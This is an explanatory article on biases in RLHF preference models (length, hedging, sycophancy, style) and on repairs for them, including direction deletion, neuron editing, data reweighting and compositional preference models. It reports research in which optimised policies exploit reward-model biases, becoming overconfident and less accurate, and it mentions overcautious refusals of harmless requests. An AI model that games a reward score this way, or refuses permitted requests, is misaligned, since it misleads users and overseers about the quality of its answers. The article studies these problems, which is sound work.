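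The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation in how the responses ranked. However, all five preference models gave higher scores to text that was relatively probable under Qwen2.5-7B, with larger correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards familiar phrasing, but the evidence is weaker than for the other biases because nobody varied the style while holding the content fixed. All three Skywork models gave lower scores to text typical of the older Llama 2 models, though a preference for better answers could produce the same pattern.

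### Deleting a direction from the hidden state

The proposed repair works on a finished preference model and needs no retraining. For length, the researchers took the model's last hidden states for verbose correct answers and for concise correct answers to the same questions. They averaged each group, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1:

$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{verbose}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{verbose}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}} \rVert}.$$

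This vector is called a difference-of-means probe. For a new response with hidden state $h$, the product $p \cdot h$ measures how far the response lies along the length direction. The repair subtracts that part before the scalar head computes the score:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the whole component. Because the scalar head is linear, the score changes by $-\alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$, where $w$ contains the head's weights. Suppose $w \cdot p = 0.5$, and $p \cdot h$ is 4 for a padded answer and 1 for a short one. The length direction then adds 2.0 to the padded answer's score and 0.5 to the short one's, and the repair removes this 1.5-point advantage. To remove several directions at once, the researchers first make them perpendicular to avoid subtracting any shared part twice.

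The repair worked well for hedging, bringing the average penalty in each model down to between −3.6 and 1.8 points. But it also reduced the penalty for needless hedging. On arithmetic questions that Skywork-Llama-8B ranked correctly, the model had always scored the plain correct answer above the hedged version. After the repair, it did so only 60% of the time. The repair was less reliable for position bias. The variation in DeBERTa's arithmetic accuracy fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, but Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.6.

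The repair did not work for sycophancy, because the agreement direction contained both useful and harmful agreement, and deleting it removed both. On one question set, deleting the direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B reduced the rate at which the model accepted a user's wrong answer from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, the deletion also reduced the rate at which it accepted the user's correct answer, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

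A further test supports this explanation. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the hidden states and measured their AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For telling verbose answers from concise ones, the AUC was 0.84–1.00, and removing one direction lowered it to 0.51–0.77. For telling harmful agreement from useful agreement, the AUC was only 0.49–0.77 before any removal, so there was no clear direction to remove. Fein and colleagues also classify writing style as too complex for this repair, but their evidence for this is less convincing, because removing one direction lowered the AUC for style from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, much as it did for length.

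Deleting the length, position and hedging directions together had little effect on overall accuracy, lowering the RewardBench 2 average from 70.1% to 69.3%. But deletion can change the size of the score gaps between responses much more than their ranking. In one Skywork model, deleting the hedging direction shrank the average gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2. With the same KL penalty, reinforcement learning would then optimize the model's score much less strongly.

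Current models also benefited little in best-of-64 sampling on arithmetic. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of the gain came from DeBERTa, and the four newer models averaged 69.4% both before and after. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that removing one bias can redirect a policy towards another.

### Why the score is hard to read from inside

All of these tests require someone to guess in advance what a preference model might reward. Reading the reasons directly from the network would avoid that guesswork. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) released a software library for doing this and tried it on an earlier Skywork model and on ArmoRM, which combines scores for 19 objectives.

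Both networks have 32 layers. Each layer adds two vectors to a running total: one from an attention step, which gathers information from other tokens, and one from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The final hidden state is the sum of these vectors and the initial one, $h_0$. Apart from a normalization step, the score is therefore an exact sum as well:

$$r = w \cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{32} \big(w \cdot a_\ell + w \cdot m_\ell\big) + b,$$

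where $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the attention and MLP vectors of layer $\ell$. Calculating each term is called attribution. For both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 response pairs.

Nadaf then tested whether the components with large contributions also had large effects on the score when altered. The test, called activation patching, replaces one component's output for the preferred response with its output for the rejected response, runs the rest of the network and records the change in score. If attribution identified the important components, ranking them by contribution would give a similar order to ranking them by patching effect. The average rank correlation across the 64 components was −0.256 for the Skywork model and −0.027 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork example, the last MLP had the largest contribution, 5.60, but replacing its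 output had almost no effect. Replacing the output of the first layer's MLP changed the score by 30.31.

These averages come from only six cases, one response pair for each of three qualities in each of two models, and the individual correlations ranged from −0.445 to 0.125. These results give no reason to trust attribution, but they don't show that large contributors generally matter less.

Nadaf attributes this pattern to redundant paths in the network, which let other components compensate for the loss of a late one, while everything depends on the early layers. Redundancy cannot fully explain the last MLP's small effect, because no later layer remains to compensate. That effect makes more sense if the last MLP adds a similar amount to both responses' scores. The final score gap between helpful and less helpful responses averaged only 6.4 in this model, so the figure of 30.31 probably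 means that replacing the first MLP's output disrupted the whole computation.

Attribution shows where a scalar model's network adds to the score, but not which property of the response caused the addition. Searching for directions with recognizable meanings does not fully solve this problem. Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts from the Skywork model, and adding any of them to the hidden state raised the score. The six included both confidence and hedging, which should have opposite effects if the labels were accurate.

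### Editing neurons

Two other repairs from 2026 focus on style. Human votes favour some styles, but this is not necessarily a mistake. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 127,092 French votes between chatbots. A one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for length, vocabulary and which chatbot wrote the answer. The votes cannot show whether the bold text swayed people or tended to appear in clearer answers.

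RM-Bench, a benchmark that both repairs use, avoids this problem by pairing correct and incorrect responses in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The correct response is longer or more heavily formatted on the Easy split, the incorrect one is on the Hard split, and the two match in style on the Normal split.

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) edit individual neurons inside reward models. They measure five features in 500 benchmark examples: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the prompt. For each feature, they find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with it. Whenever the model scores a response, they fix those neurons at their median values, so that differences in style can no longer affect the score through those neurons.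 This changes 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a 2-billion-parameter model, and under 0.1% in the larger FsfairX.

The edit had small effects. Accuracy on the Hard split rose by 1.9 points for GRM and fell by 0.8 for FsfairX. Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that their method avoids the losses that other repairs cause on the Easy split, but this may be mainly because it changes so little. When FsfairX labelled new training data, it picked the longer response 63% of the time both with and without the edit.

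GRM gave better results when the researchers used its scores to train a Llama policy. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison with GPT-4 Turbo's answers, rose from 47.5% to 50.1%, and its length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.5% to 41.9%. A simple penalty of 0.001 per character raised the length-adjusted rate further, to 44.5%, but lowered the unadjusted rate to 40.2%.

### Reweighting the training data

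Changing the data is an older idea. Singhal and colleagues balanced their datasets so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones. On one dataset, this reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On another, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, instead estimate the effect of each training pair. They start with a trained preference model and sample many slightly different versions of its weights that still fit the data. If the versions that fit a particular pair better also do better on the Hard split, then giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. The estimated effect is called a susceptibility. For benchmark split $i$ and training pair $j$, it is

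$$\chi_{ij} = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_i,\, \ell_j - L),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the loss on the split, $\ell_j$ the loss on the pair and $L$ the average training loss.

The researchers then choose how they want the benchmark losses to change. Their main target was $d\mu = (2, -1, -2)$ for Easy, Normal and Hard, which deliberately makes the model worse on Easy. The new weight for each pair is

$$\rho_j = 1 + \kappa\,(\chi^{+} d\mu)_j.$$

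The pseudo-inverse of $\chi$, written $\chi^{+}$, turns the desired changes into the smallest suitable changes in the weights, and $\kappa$ sets their strength. About 5% of pairs received a negative weight, so the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs. They then retrained the preference model on the reweighted data.

With a Gemma 2 9B model and 74,508 training pairs, accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. Easy accuracy fell by almost as much, from 87.6% to 73.6%, and RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The Hard gain is less surprising because RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test.

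The worst side effect was on harmless requests that a naive safety filter might refuse, where accuracy on the Easy split fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Because every weight belongs to a specific training pair, Wang and colleagues could look for the cause. They found 2,112 pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. The method had treated these pairs largely as examples of length bias and reduced their average weight to 0.27, although the model also learned from them not to refuse harmless requests. Resetting their weights to 1 shrank the drop in Easy accuracy from 44.1 points to 13.3 without reducing the gain on the Hard split.

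A more detailed target, with separate losses for five kinds of request, avoided most of this damage but lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy by 4.3 points. The table shows the change in RM-Bench accuracy, in percentage points, for both targets, neuron editing, the simple length penalty and SteerRM, which switches off Markdown-related features inside the network.

| Repair | Preference model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
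|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron editing | GRM | −0.5 | +0.4 | +1.9 | +0.6 |
| Neuron editing | FsfairX | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Length penalty | FsfairX | −6.0 | +1.4 | +9.7 | +1.7 |
| SteerRM | Tulu-3-8B-RM | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | +1.6 |
| Reweighting, 3 losses | Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 |
| Reweighting, 15 losses | Gemma 2 9B | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 |

Three very different repairs gain about ten points on Hard and lose about six on Easy. The preference models differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a length penalty can achieve much of what the more resource-intensive methods do on this benchmark. Length doesn't explain everything, though. When Wang and colleagues reweighted the training pairs by length alone, the model became more accurate on Hard than on Easy and lost much more on RewardBench 2.

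Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, while the length penalty and SteerRM need no training. The weights derived from the susceptibilities can be reused within a model family. The weights from the simpler target, applied unchanged, raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 13.6 points on the 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B.

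## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

On RM-Bench, a simple length penalty did about as well as repairs that needed far more resources. But RM-Bench tests reward models on responses written in advance, while a policy trained on the repaired score writes its own. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained policies with a length penalty and then tested them on other abilities.

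### What the penalty changed

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, and the preference model was Skywork-Llama-8B. For each prompt, the policy wrote four responses of up to 256 tokens. A reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then made the responses that scored above the group's average more likely. With $n$ for the number of tokens in a response, the reward was

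$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}.$$

With $\lambda = 8$, a 200-token answer loses 16 points and a 150-token answer loses 12. The researchers tried $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds for 600 steps.

They then gave every policy 1,000 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA and had it state the probability that each of its answers was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers. Another 1,000 questions came from MMLU, which is multiple choice. The AUC row shows how well the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

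| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The stronger penalty shortened responses by 17% and lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 15 percentage points, while MMLU accuracy stayed about the same. Training without a penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. The size of the accuracy drop is uncertain, because the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 29% to 52%. With 1,000 questions per policy, most of that width must come from differences between seeds. The researchers also tested whether the policies abandoned correct answers when a user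 pushed back, and found no significant change.

The policy became more overconfident with the length penalty, mainly because it was wrong more often. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points with $\lambda = 8$. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 extra points, and higher stated confidence accounts for the other 4.

Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution", in which a repair removes one bias and optimization then exploits another. They suggest that models often write longer answers when unsure because they hedge. A length penalty discourages that hedging, and the preference model already favours answers that sound certain. The same preference model has other biases that a policy could exploit. In a separate audit, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that it rewarded 10 of 17 candidate features that a strong AI judge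 disliked, including triple spaces between words and a fabricated quotation from an official.

### Why removing one feature can move another

To explain the effect, the researchers first define how much a score relies on each feature. Take a set of test responses, measure features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ on each one, and find the weighted sum of features that best matches the score:

$$g = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\Big[\big(r - a_1\phi_1 - \dots - a_K\phi_K\big)^2\Big].$$

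The weight $g_k$ measures how much the score relies on feature $k$. To repair the score for feature 1, we subtract that feature's contribution, which gives $r' = r - g_1\phi_1$.

On the test responses, the best fit with two features splits the score into $g_1\phi_1 + g_2\phi_2 + e$, where the remainder $e$ has no linear relation to either feature. Subtracting $g_1\phi_1$ leaves $g_2\phi_2 + e$, and the best fit to that has weights 0 and $g_2$. A developer who checks the repair on these responses will find that the reliance on length is gone and the reliance on confidence is unchanged.

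The optimized policy can still become more confident, because features go together in the responses it writes. Suppose a score is simply length plus confidence, each measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's average. In that policy's responses, length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence, since longer answers hedge more, and 0.3 with accuracy. Confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated. If the features are normally distributed, the optimal policy under a KL penalty shifts the average of feature $j$ by

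$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k g_k\,\rho_{jk},$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between features $j$ and $k$. With $\beta = 1$, the original score raises confidence by $1 \times 1 + 1 \times (-0.5) = 0.5$. After the repair, the calculation is $1 \times 1 + 0 \times (-0.5) = 1$.

| Score that the policy optimizes | Shift in length | Shift in confidence | Shift in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence + length | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
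| Confidence only (length removed) | −0.5 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Confidence − length (penalty too strong) | −1.5 | +1.5 | −0.3 |

The reliance on confidence is 1 in every row. Confidence rises when the reward for length is removed, because that reward had favoured long, hedged answers and so partly offset the reward for sounding certain. Removing it also loses a small gain in accuracy that came with longer answers. A penalty twice as strong as necessary raises confidence and lowers accuracy further.

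The penalty's effect on confidence depends on the sign of the correlation between length and confidence. If the starting policy's longer answers sounded more confident, with a correlation of +0.5, removing the length bias would also lower the shift in confidence from 1.5 to 1.0.

### Outcomes that a fixed test set cannot tell apart

Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair by comparing the policy optimized on the original score with the policy optimized on the repaired score. They check whether average true quality changed and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed.

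| True quality | No other spurious feature shifts | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Removing length from the example score is harmful substitution, because confidence rises by 0.5 and accuracy falls by 0.3.

Their main theorem is that no score calculated on a fixed test set can always distinguish between success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. The proof constructs four starting policies that have the same preference model, repair and test set but different outcomes. The table below adapts the proof to the example. In every row, the preference model's score is length plus confidence, and the repair removes length.

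| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

These correlations describe the responses that each starting policy writes. The test set contains other responses, which are the same in every row, so accuracy, win rates and correlations with length are the same too. Even if the developer knew the true quality of every test response, they still wouldn't know how length, confidence and accuracy are correlated in the policy's own responses. Adding more kinds of test question wouldn't show this either.

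One exception is when the test responses come from the starting policy. A developer who knows $\beta$ can then weight each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the formula for the optimal policy, to estimate what the optimized policy would write. The estimate becomes unreliable when optimization favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces, because the sample will contain few or none of them.

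A second theorem shows that it is enough to optimize a policy on each version of the score and measure the changes in true quality and in every other spurious feature. This follows almost directly from how the researchers define the outcomes. Developers can use the theorem to decide what to measure, but it doesn't make true quality, which is usually the hardest of these, any easier to measure.

Test sets are still useful despite the impossibility result. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten preference models on data with different amounts of label noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, was correlated with the quality of the resulting policies, with rank correlations of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. A test score is therefore decent evidence of which preference model is better,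 but much weaker evidence that a particular fix had no side effects.

### A repair that passed its own test

A published correction for length bias also showed the difference between test responses and the responses a policy chooses. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) estimate the average score of responses at each length and subtract that average from each response's score. This should leave only the part that length cannot predict.

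Lamparth and colleagues retested the repair on the five preference models that Fein and colleagues had studied. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model generated 64 responses to each prompt, and each preference model selected the response it scored highest. On prompts from AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between score and length across all responses fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so the repair seemed to work.

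But best-of-64 sampling only compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation went from 0.065 to −0.138, turning a weak preference for longer answers into a stronger preference for shorter ones. The calibration fits one curve to all prompts, so it can remove differences in length between prompts while distorting comparisons within them.

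The consequences were mostly small. Length-adjusted win rates against the responses that the original scores selected ranged from 48.2% to 51.2%. Two preference models did significantly worse and two did significantly better. The largest loss was on arithmetic, where accuracy with the Allen Institute's model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Deleting a length direction from the hidden state did better on AlpacaEval, with win rates above 50% for four of the five models, but only 46.2% for the Allen Institute's. The researchers did not measure confidence or other features in this retest, so they could not distinguish overcorrection from substitution.

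### Thirty published repairs

The researchers also surveyed 30 papers on repairing biases in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to show a clean success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the best-of-64 retest. Twelve others reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out side effects. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the repair's effect on policy quality. These include the paper on reweighting by Wang, Donoway and Murfet, who trained preference models but no policies. None of the 30 papers measured the resulting policy's confidence.

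This finding mostly reflects missing evidence. Some of the twelve repairs may well be clean successes, and the standard is strict, since any unmeasured spurious feature leaves the result open. Policies are still worth checking, as Singhal and colleagues' results with balanced datasets show. Simulated judges preferred the policy trained with balanced data to the ordinary one 57% of the time on one dataset, but only 44% on another.

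The recommended checks are fairly cheap compared with training a chatbot:

- Use the repaired score in best-of-n sampling or a short reinforcement learning run, and report the change in quality along with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy at a minimum.
- Repeat this with at least two starting policies from different model families.
- Report how widely the scores spread before and after the repair, because halving every score gap has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling the KL penalty.
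- If quality falls, apply the repair at partial strength. If a weaker version helps, the original was too strong, and if no strength helps, the repair probably removed something useful.

They also advise estimating quality with a judge that doesn't share the preference model's criteria. A policy that passes all these checks may still have shifted towards a feature that isn't on the list.

### Weak points in the argument

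Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if expected quality does not depend on it among responses to the same prompt that match on every other listed feature. Whether a feature counts as spurious can therefore change with the list of features and the test responses. The definition also needs responses that differ in only one feature, and these may not exist, since a three-word answer, for example, has no room for twenty exclamation marks.

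Length is hard to classify because longer answers are sometimes better, so the definition would count length as relevant to quality even though developers treat it as a bias. The researchers answer that anyone who targets a feature has declared it spurious. This keeps the classification usable but makes it depend partly on the developer's choice.

It is similarly unclear whether confidence is spurious in the main experiment. Across questions, stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.72 before the penalty had any effect, so it was informative. It might still be spurious among different answers to the same question, which is the comparison the definition requires, but the researchers did not test this. If confidence is not spurious, the result would count as overcorrection, though the fall in accuracy is equally bad either way.

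The classification also counts any shift in another spurious feature as substitution, even a decrease. In the original proof, the second spurious feature decreases after the repair, although the score rewards that feature. Most readers would call that a welcome side effect. Reversing the sign of one correlation, as in the table above, makes the second bias grow instead, so the theorem still holds.

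The theorems assume that the policy reaches the exact optimum under the KL penalty, which real training only approximates. The impossibility proof also uses normally distributed features and a score that is a plain sum of them. It shows that a test set can miss a harmful repair, but not how often this happens.

The experiment covers one preference model, one policy and one set of training prompts. The researchers did not measure whether responses contained less hedging or whether the policy learned to refuse trivia questions, so their explanation remains a plausible guess. The 256-token limit was also close to the average response length, so it probably cut off many answers during training.

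The penalty may have been too strong. Training without it lengthened responses only from 192 to 204 tokens, and $\lambda = 4$ already brought them back to 188. At that strength TriviaQA accuracy was 52%, with an interval of 47% to 57%, so there may have been little or no harm. The clear damage appeared at $\lambda = 8$, which pushed responses well below their original length. This fits the last row of the example, where the score rewards short answers, better than a repair that only neutralizes a bias.

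Evidence from other length penalties is mixed. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues penalized length while training three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and saw quality decline late in training, and the main remaining problem was overcautious refusals. Such refusals are nearly the opposite of overconfidence, but Miao and colleagues did not compare them with those of an unpenalized policy. In the write-up *side effects of length penalty in rl*, Luc Feron and a co-author describe training two other small models on mathematics with a penalty on reasoning length. They found some laziness and shortcuts, but nothing they considered too concerning, and the models' reasoning became more faithful on multiple-choice questions that included a hint. Mathematics training usually rewards checkable answers, so those runs were probably not affected by a preference model scoring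 confident answers higher.

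## Scoring thirteen named features: the compositional preference model

Deleting a direction, reweighting pairs and penalizing length all start with a score whose features nobody chose. Go and colleagues, who described the two weaknesses of scalar preference models, proposed choosing the features first. In their compositional preference model (CPM), a language model rates each response on thirteen named features, and a simple formula combines the ratings into a score. Human comparisons determine only the formula's weights. The researchers expected the model to overfit less because it has so few weights to fit, and its scores to be easier to interpret because each part has a name.

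### From thirteen ratings to one score

Go and colleagues picked the features by hand. They range from broad ones, such as helpfulness and relevance, to narrower ones, such as repetitiveness and whether the reply takes the user's context into account. Each feature has its own prompt, which contains the conversation and an instruction to give a rating from 1 to 10. For factuality, 1 means "egregiously incorrect" and 10 means "fully correct".

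The model that gives these ratings is called the feature extractor. The researchers tried GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They also added the response's length in tokens as a fourteenth feature, because doing so helped on the SHP dataset.

The extractor rates each feature in a separate context, without access to its other ratings. Later evidence supports this choice. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models graded student essays, and sub-scores from a single call reflected a common impression of the essay. Requesting each sub-score in its own call halved this effect.

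Next, the researchers standardize each feature by subtracting its average over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. With $r_c(x,y)$ for the standardized value of feature $c$ and $\lambda_c$ for its weight, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{c=1}^{14} \lambda_c\,\big[r_c(x,y_A) - r_c(x,y_B)\big]\Big).$$

The weights are fitted by logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. A penalty keeps the weights small, and its form and strength are chosen by five-fold cross-validation on the training data. The score of a single response is $\sum_c \lambda_c r_c(x,y)$, which is zero if the response is average on every feature.

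The compositional preference model is still a Bradley-Terry model, but its score is a weighted sum of fourteen features instead of a function that a network can learn freely. It therefore cannot represent cyclic preferences either. It also needs many calls to the extractor. Go and colleagues sampled 20,000 pairs from each dataset, so collecting thirteen ratings for each of the 40,000 responses takes 520,000 calls per dataset.

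### One comparison worked through

In one published example, a user asks what they can create with Java. One response explains that Java is a language for making computer applications, and the other is the single word "Robots". The table shows GPT-3.5's standardized ratings for the three features with the largest weights on HH-RLHF.

| Feature | Longer response | "Robots" | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
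|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.209 | 0.509 | 0.700 | 0.246 | 0.172 |
| Enough detail | 0.913 | −0.075 | 0.988 | 0.235 | 0.232 |
| Factuality | 1.690 | −0.569 | 2.259 | 0.187 | 0.422 |

The contributions add up to about 0.83, so from these features alone the longer response's chance of winning is $\sigma(0.83)$, or 70%. The paper also reports equal readability ratings for the two responses and a higher rating for the longer one's use of context. The difference in context use adds 0.10, which raises the probability to 72%.

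A scalar preference model would have returned only the total, but here a reader can see that factuality supplies half of the lead and question it. The published factuality values are evenly spaced, so they convert back to ratings on the original scale, where the longer response got 10 and "Robots" got 2. But "Robots" isn't false, since people do program robots in Java. In another example, a reply that falsely credits the Mona Lisa to a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" in the late 18th century got a higher rating of 5.

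GPT-3.5 seems to have given "Robots" a lower factuality score because it is a poor answer overall. Scoring each feature in a separate context did not prevent this, presumably because the model forms an overall impression of the answer each time. So the explanation is easy to read but probably wrong about why the longer answer is better.

### What the experiments compared

The experiments used best-of-$n$ sampling. Flan-T5-Large, a policy with 780 million parameters, generated 256 responses to each of 100 held-out prompts, and each preference model selected the response it scored highest among $n$ of them. For comparison, the researchers trained a scalar preference model from Flan-T5-XL, which also served as one of the extractors. They tested the version that used GPT-3.5 as the extractor only up to $n = 16$ because of its cost.

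To test for overfitting, the researchers trained two copies of each kind of model on separate sets of 10,000 pairs. They used one copy to pick the responses and checked whether the other copy's scores stayed close to the first's as $n$ grew. The two scalar models' scores diverged, while the two CPMs' scores stayed close, even at $n = 256$ for the Flan-T5 version.

With so few weights, this result is almost guaranteed. In a well-behaved logistic regression with $p$ weights and $n$ training pairs, sampling noise adds roughly $p/2n$ to the loss on new pairs. For 14 weights, that is 0.0007 with 10,000 pairs and 0.014 with 500, compared with a loss of 0.693 for guessing. This fits their tests with training sets of 100 to 10,000 pairs, where the CPMs became stable above about 500 pairs while scalar models remained inconsistent, especially on small samples.

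This low variance is an advantage when labels are scarce, but it is not evidence against bias, because a score that only counted words would also pass the test perfectly.

The researchers also compared the models with two outside preference models, which other developers had trained on larger datasets that included HH-RLHF or SHP. When an outside model was used to pick the responses, the scores of all the models rose with $n$, and the CPMs' scores stayed closer to the outside model's. This is better evidence of generalization because the outside models were also trained on other data. But they were trained on the same human choices too, so they may share any bias in those choices.

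The outside models then served as gold models in a version of Gao and colleagues' simulated-judge experiment. The table gives the rank correlation between the average proxy score and the average gold score as $n$ increases. The proxy score rises with $n$ by design, so a value near 1 means the gold score kept rising too.

The last two columns come from a separate test with models trained on human choices. Each model picked the best of 16 responses, and Claude 2 compared that response with a random one from the same 16. A model that picked at random would win 50% of the time.

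| Preference model | Rank correlation, HH-RLHF | Rank correlation, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPM with GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| CPM with Flan-T5-XL | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Scalar, Flan-T5-XL | 0.665 | 0.057 | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| Outside model | – | – | 82.9% | 61.9% |

On SHP, the scalar proxy's score kept rising while the gold score barely rose. The Flan-T5 CPM did far better with the same underlying network and labels, which is the clearest evidence in the paper that named features reduce overoptimization. The GPT-3.5 figures are less informative because they stop at $n = 16$, where overoptimization has usually barely begun.

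The gold models are also weak substitutes for human judgment. The one for HH-RLHF is a DeBERTa model from the OpenAssistant project, and its model card, *reward model deberta v3 large v2*, reports 69.25% accuracy on Anthropic's human comparisons. A proxy can closely match such a model's scores and still reward things that people don't want.

### Where the advantage came from

The win rates support the CPM on only one dataset. On HH-RLHF, the Flan-T5 CPM beat the scalar model by 15.4 percentage points, more than three times the combined standard error. On SHP, the difference was 1.6 points with a combined standard error of 5.8, so the two models may well be equally good. The GPT-3.5 CPM did better on both datasets, but the researchers ran it only once, and its extractor is a different network from the one behind the scalar model.

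Most of the gain on HH-RLHF didn't require thirteen features. In reply to reviewers, Go and colleagues measured the Flan-T5 CPM's win rate with fewer of them:

| Features used | Win rate on HH-RLHF |
|---|---|
| 1 (helpfulness) | 70.7% |
| 3 | 71.5% |
| 6 | 75.4% |
| 10 | 73.5% |
| 14 | 74.2% |

With one feature, any positive weight gives the same ranking, so the 70.7% result required no human comparisons. Prompting Flan-T5 to rate helpfulness accounts for 11.9 of the 15.4 points by which the full CPM beat the scalar model. The other thirteen features add 3.5 points, which is within the noise. Some of that may come from breaking ties, since a single rating from 1 to 10 often gives several of 16 responses the same score.

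Go and colleagues suggest that the scalar model did badly because it had too little data, whereas a prompted model draws on what it learned in its original training. The outside model's results support this explanation. Trained in the standard way on much more data, it reached 82.9% on HH-RLHF, slightly above the best CPM. On SHP it reached 61.9%, below the GPT-3.5 CPM, though the researchers warn against reading much into a single run. The CPM may therefore be useful mainly when labels are scarce, and its lead over scalar models could shrink or disappear as the number of comparisons grows.

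Claude 2's instructions also favoured the CPM. Claude 2 had to rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and the three largest weights in the GPT-3.5 CPM are on helpfulness, detail and factuality. A preference model built from those qualities would do well with this judge even if people cared about something else. The researchers chose Claude 2 so that GPT-3.5 wouldn't judge responses it had helped select, and they averaged over both orders of presentation, but these precautions address other biases. The paper lists the absence of human judges as a limitation. It doesn't report how often a CPM predicts people's choices on held-out pairs, which would have been the most direct check.

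When GPT-3.5 rewrote all the feature descriptions, the Flan-T5 CPM's win rate was 71.7%, not significantly different from the original 74.2%, so its success does not depend on one particular wording. The win rate also rose steadily as the researchers enlarged the Flan-T5 extractor from 80 million to 3 billion parameters. Current language models should be much better extractors than any of these. But current policies are also much better than Flan-T5-Large at writing answers that merely look good, and the experiments provide no evidence about how well a CPM scores such answers.

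### Reading the weights

The weights are supposed to show what people value. A weight of 0.246 on helpfulness means that raising a response's helpfulness by one standard deviation multiplies its odds of winning by $e^{0.246}$, or 1.28, if every other feature stays the same. The table lists all the weights for HH-RLHF.

| What a high value means | Weight with GPT-3.5 | Weight with Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
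| Helpful | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factual | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readable | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Long, in tokens | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| Specific | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| Not biased | 0.086 | 0.178 |
| Relevant | 0.071 | −0.056 |
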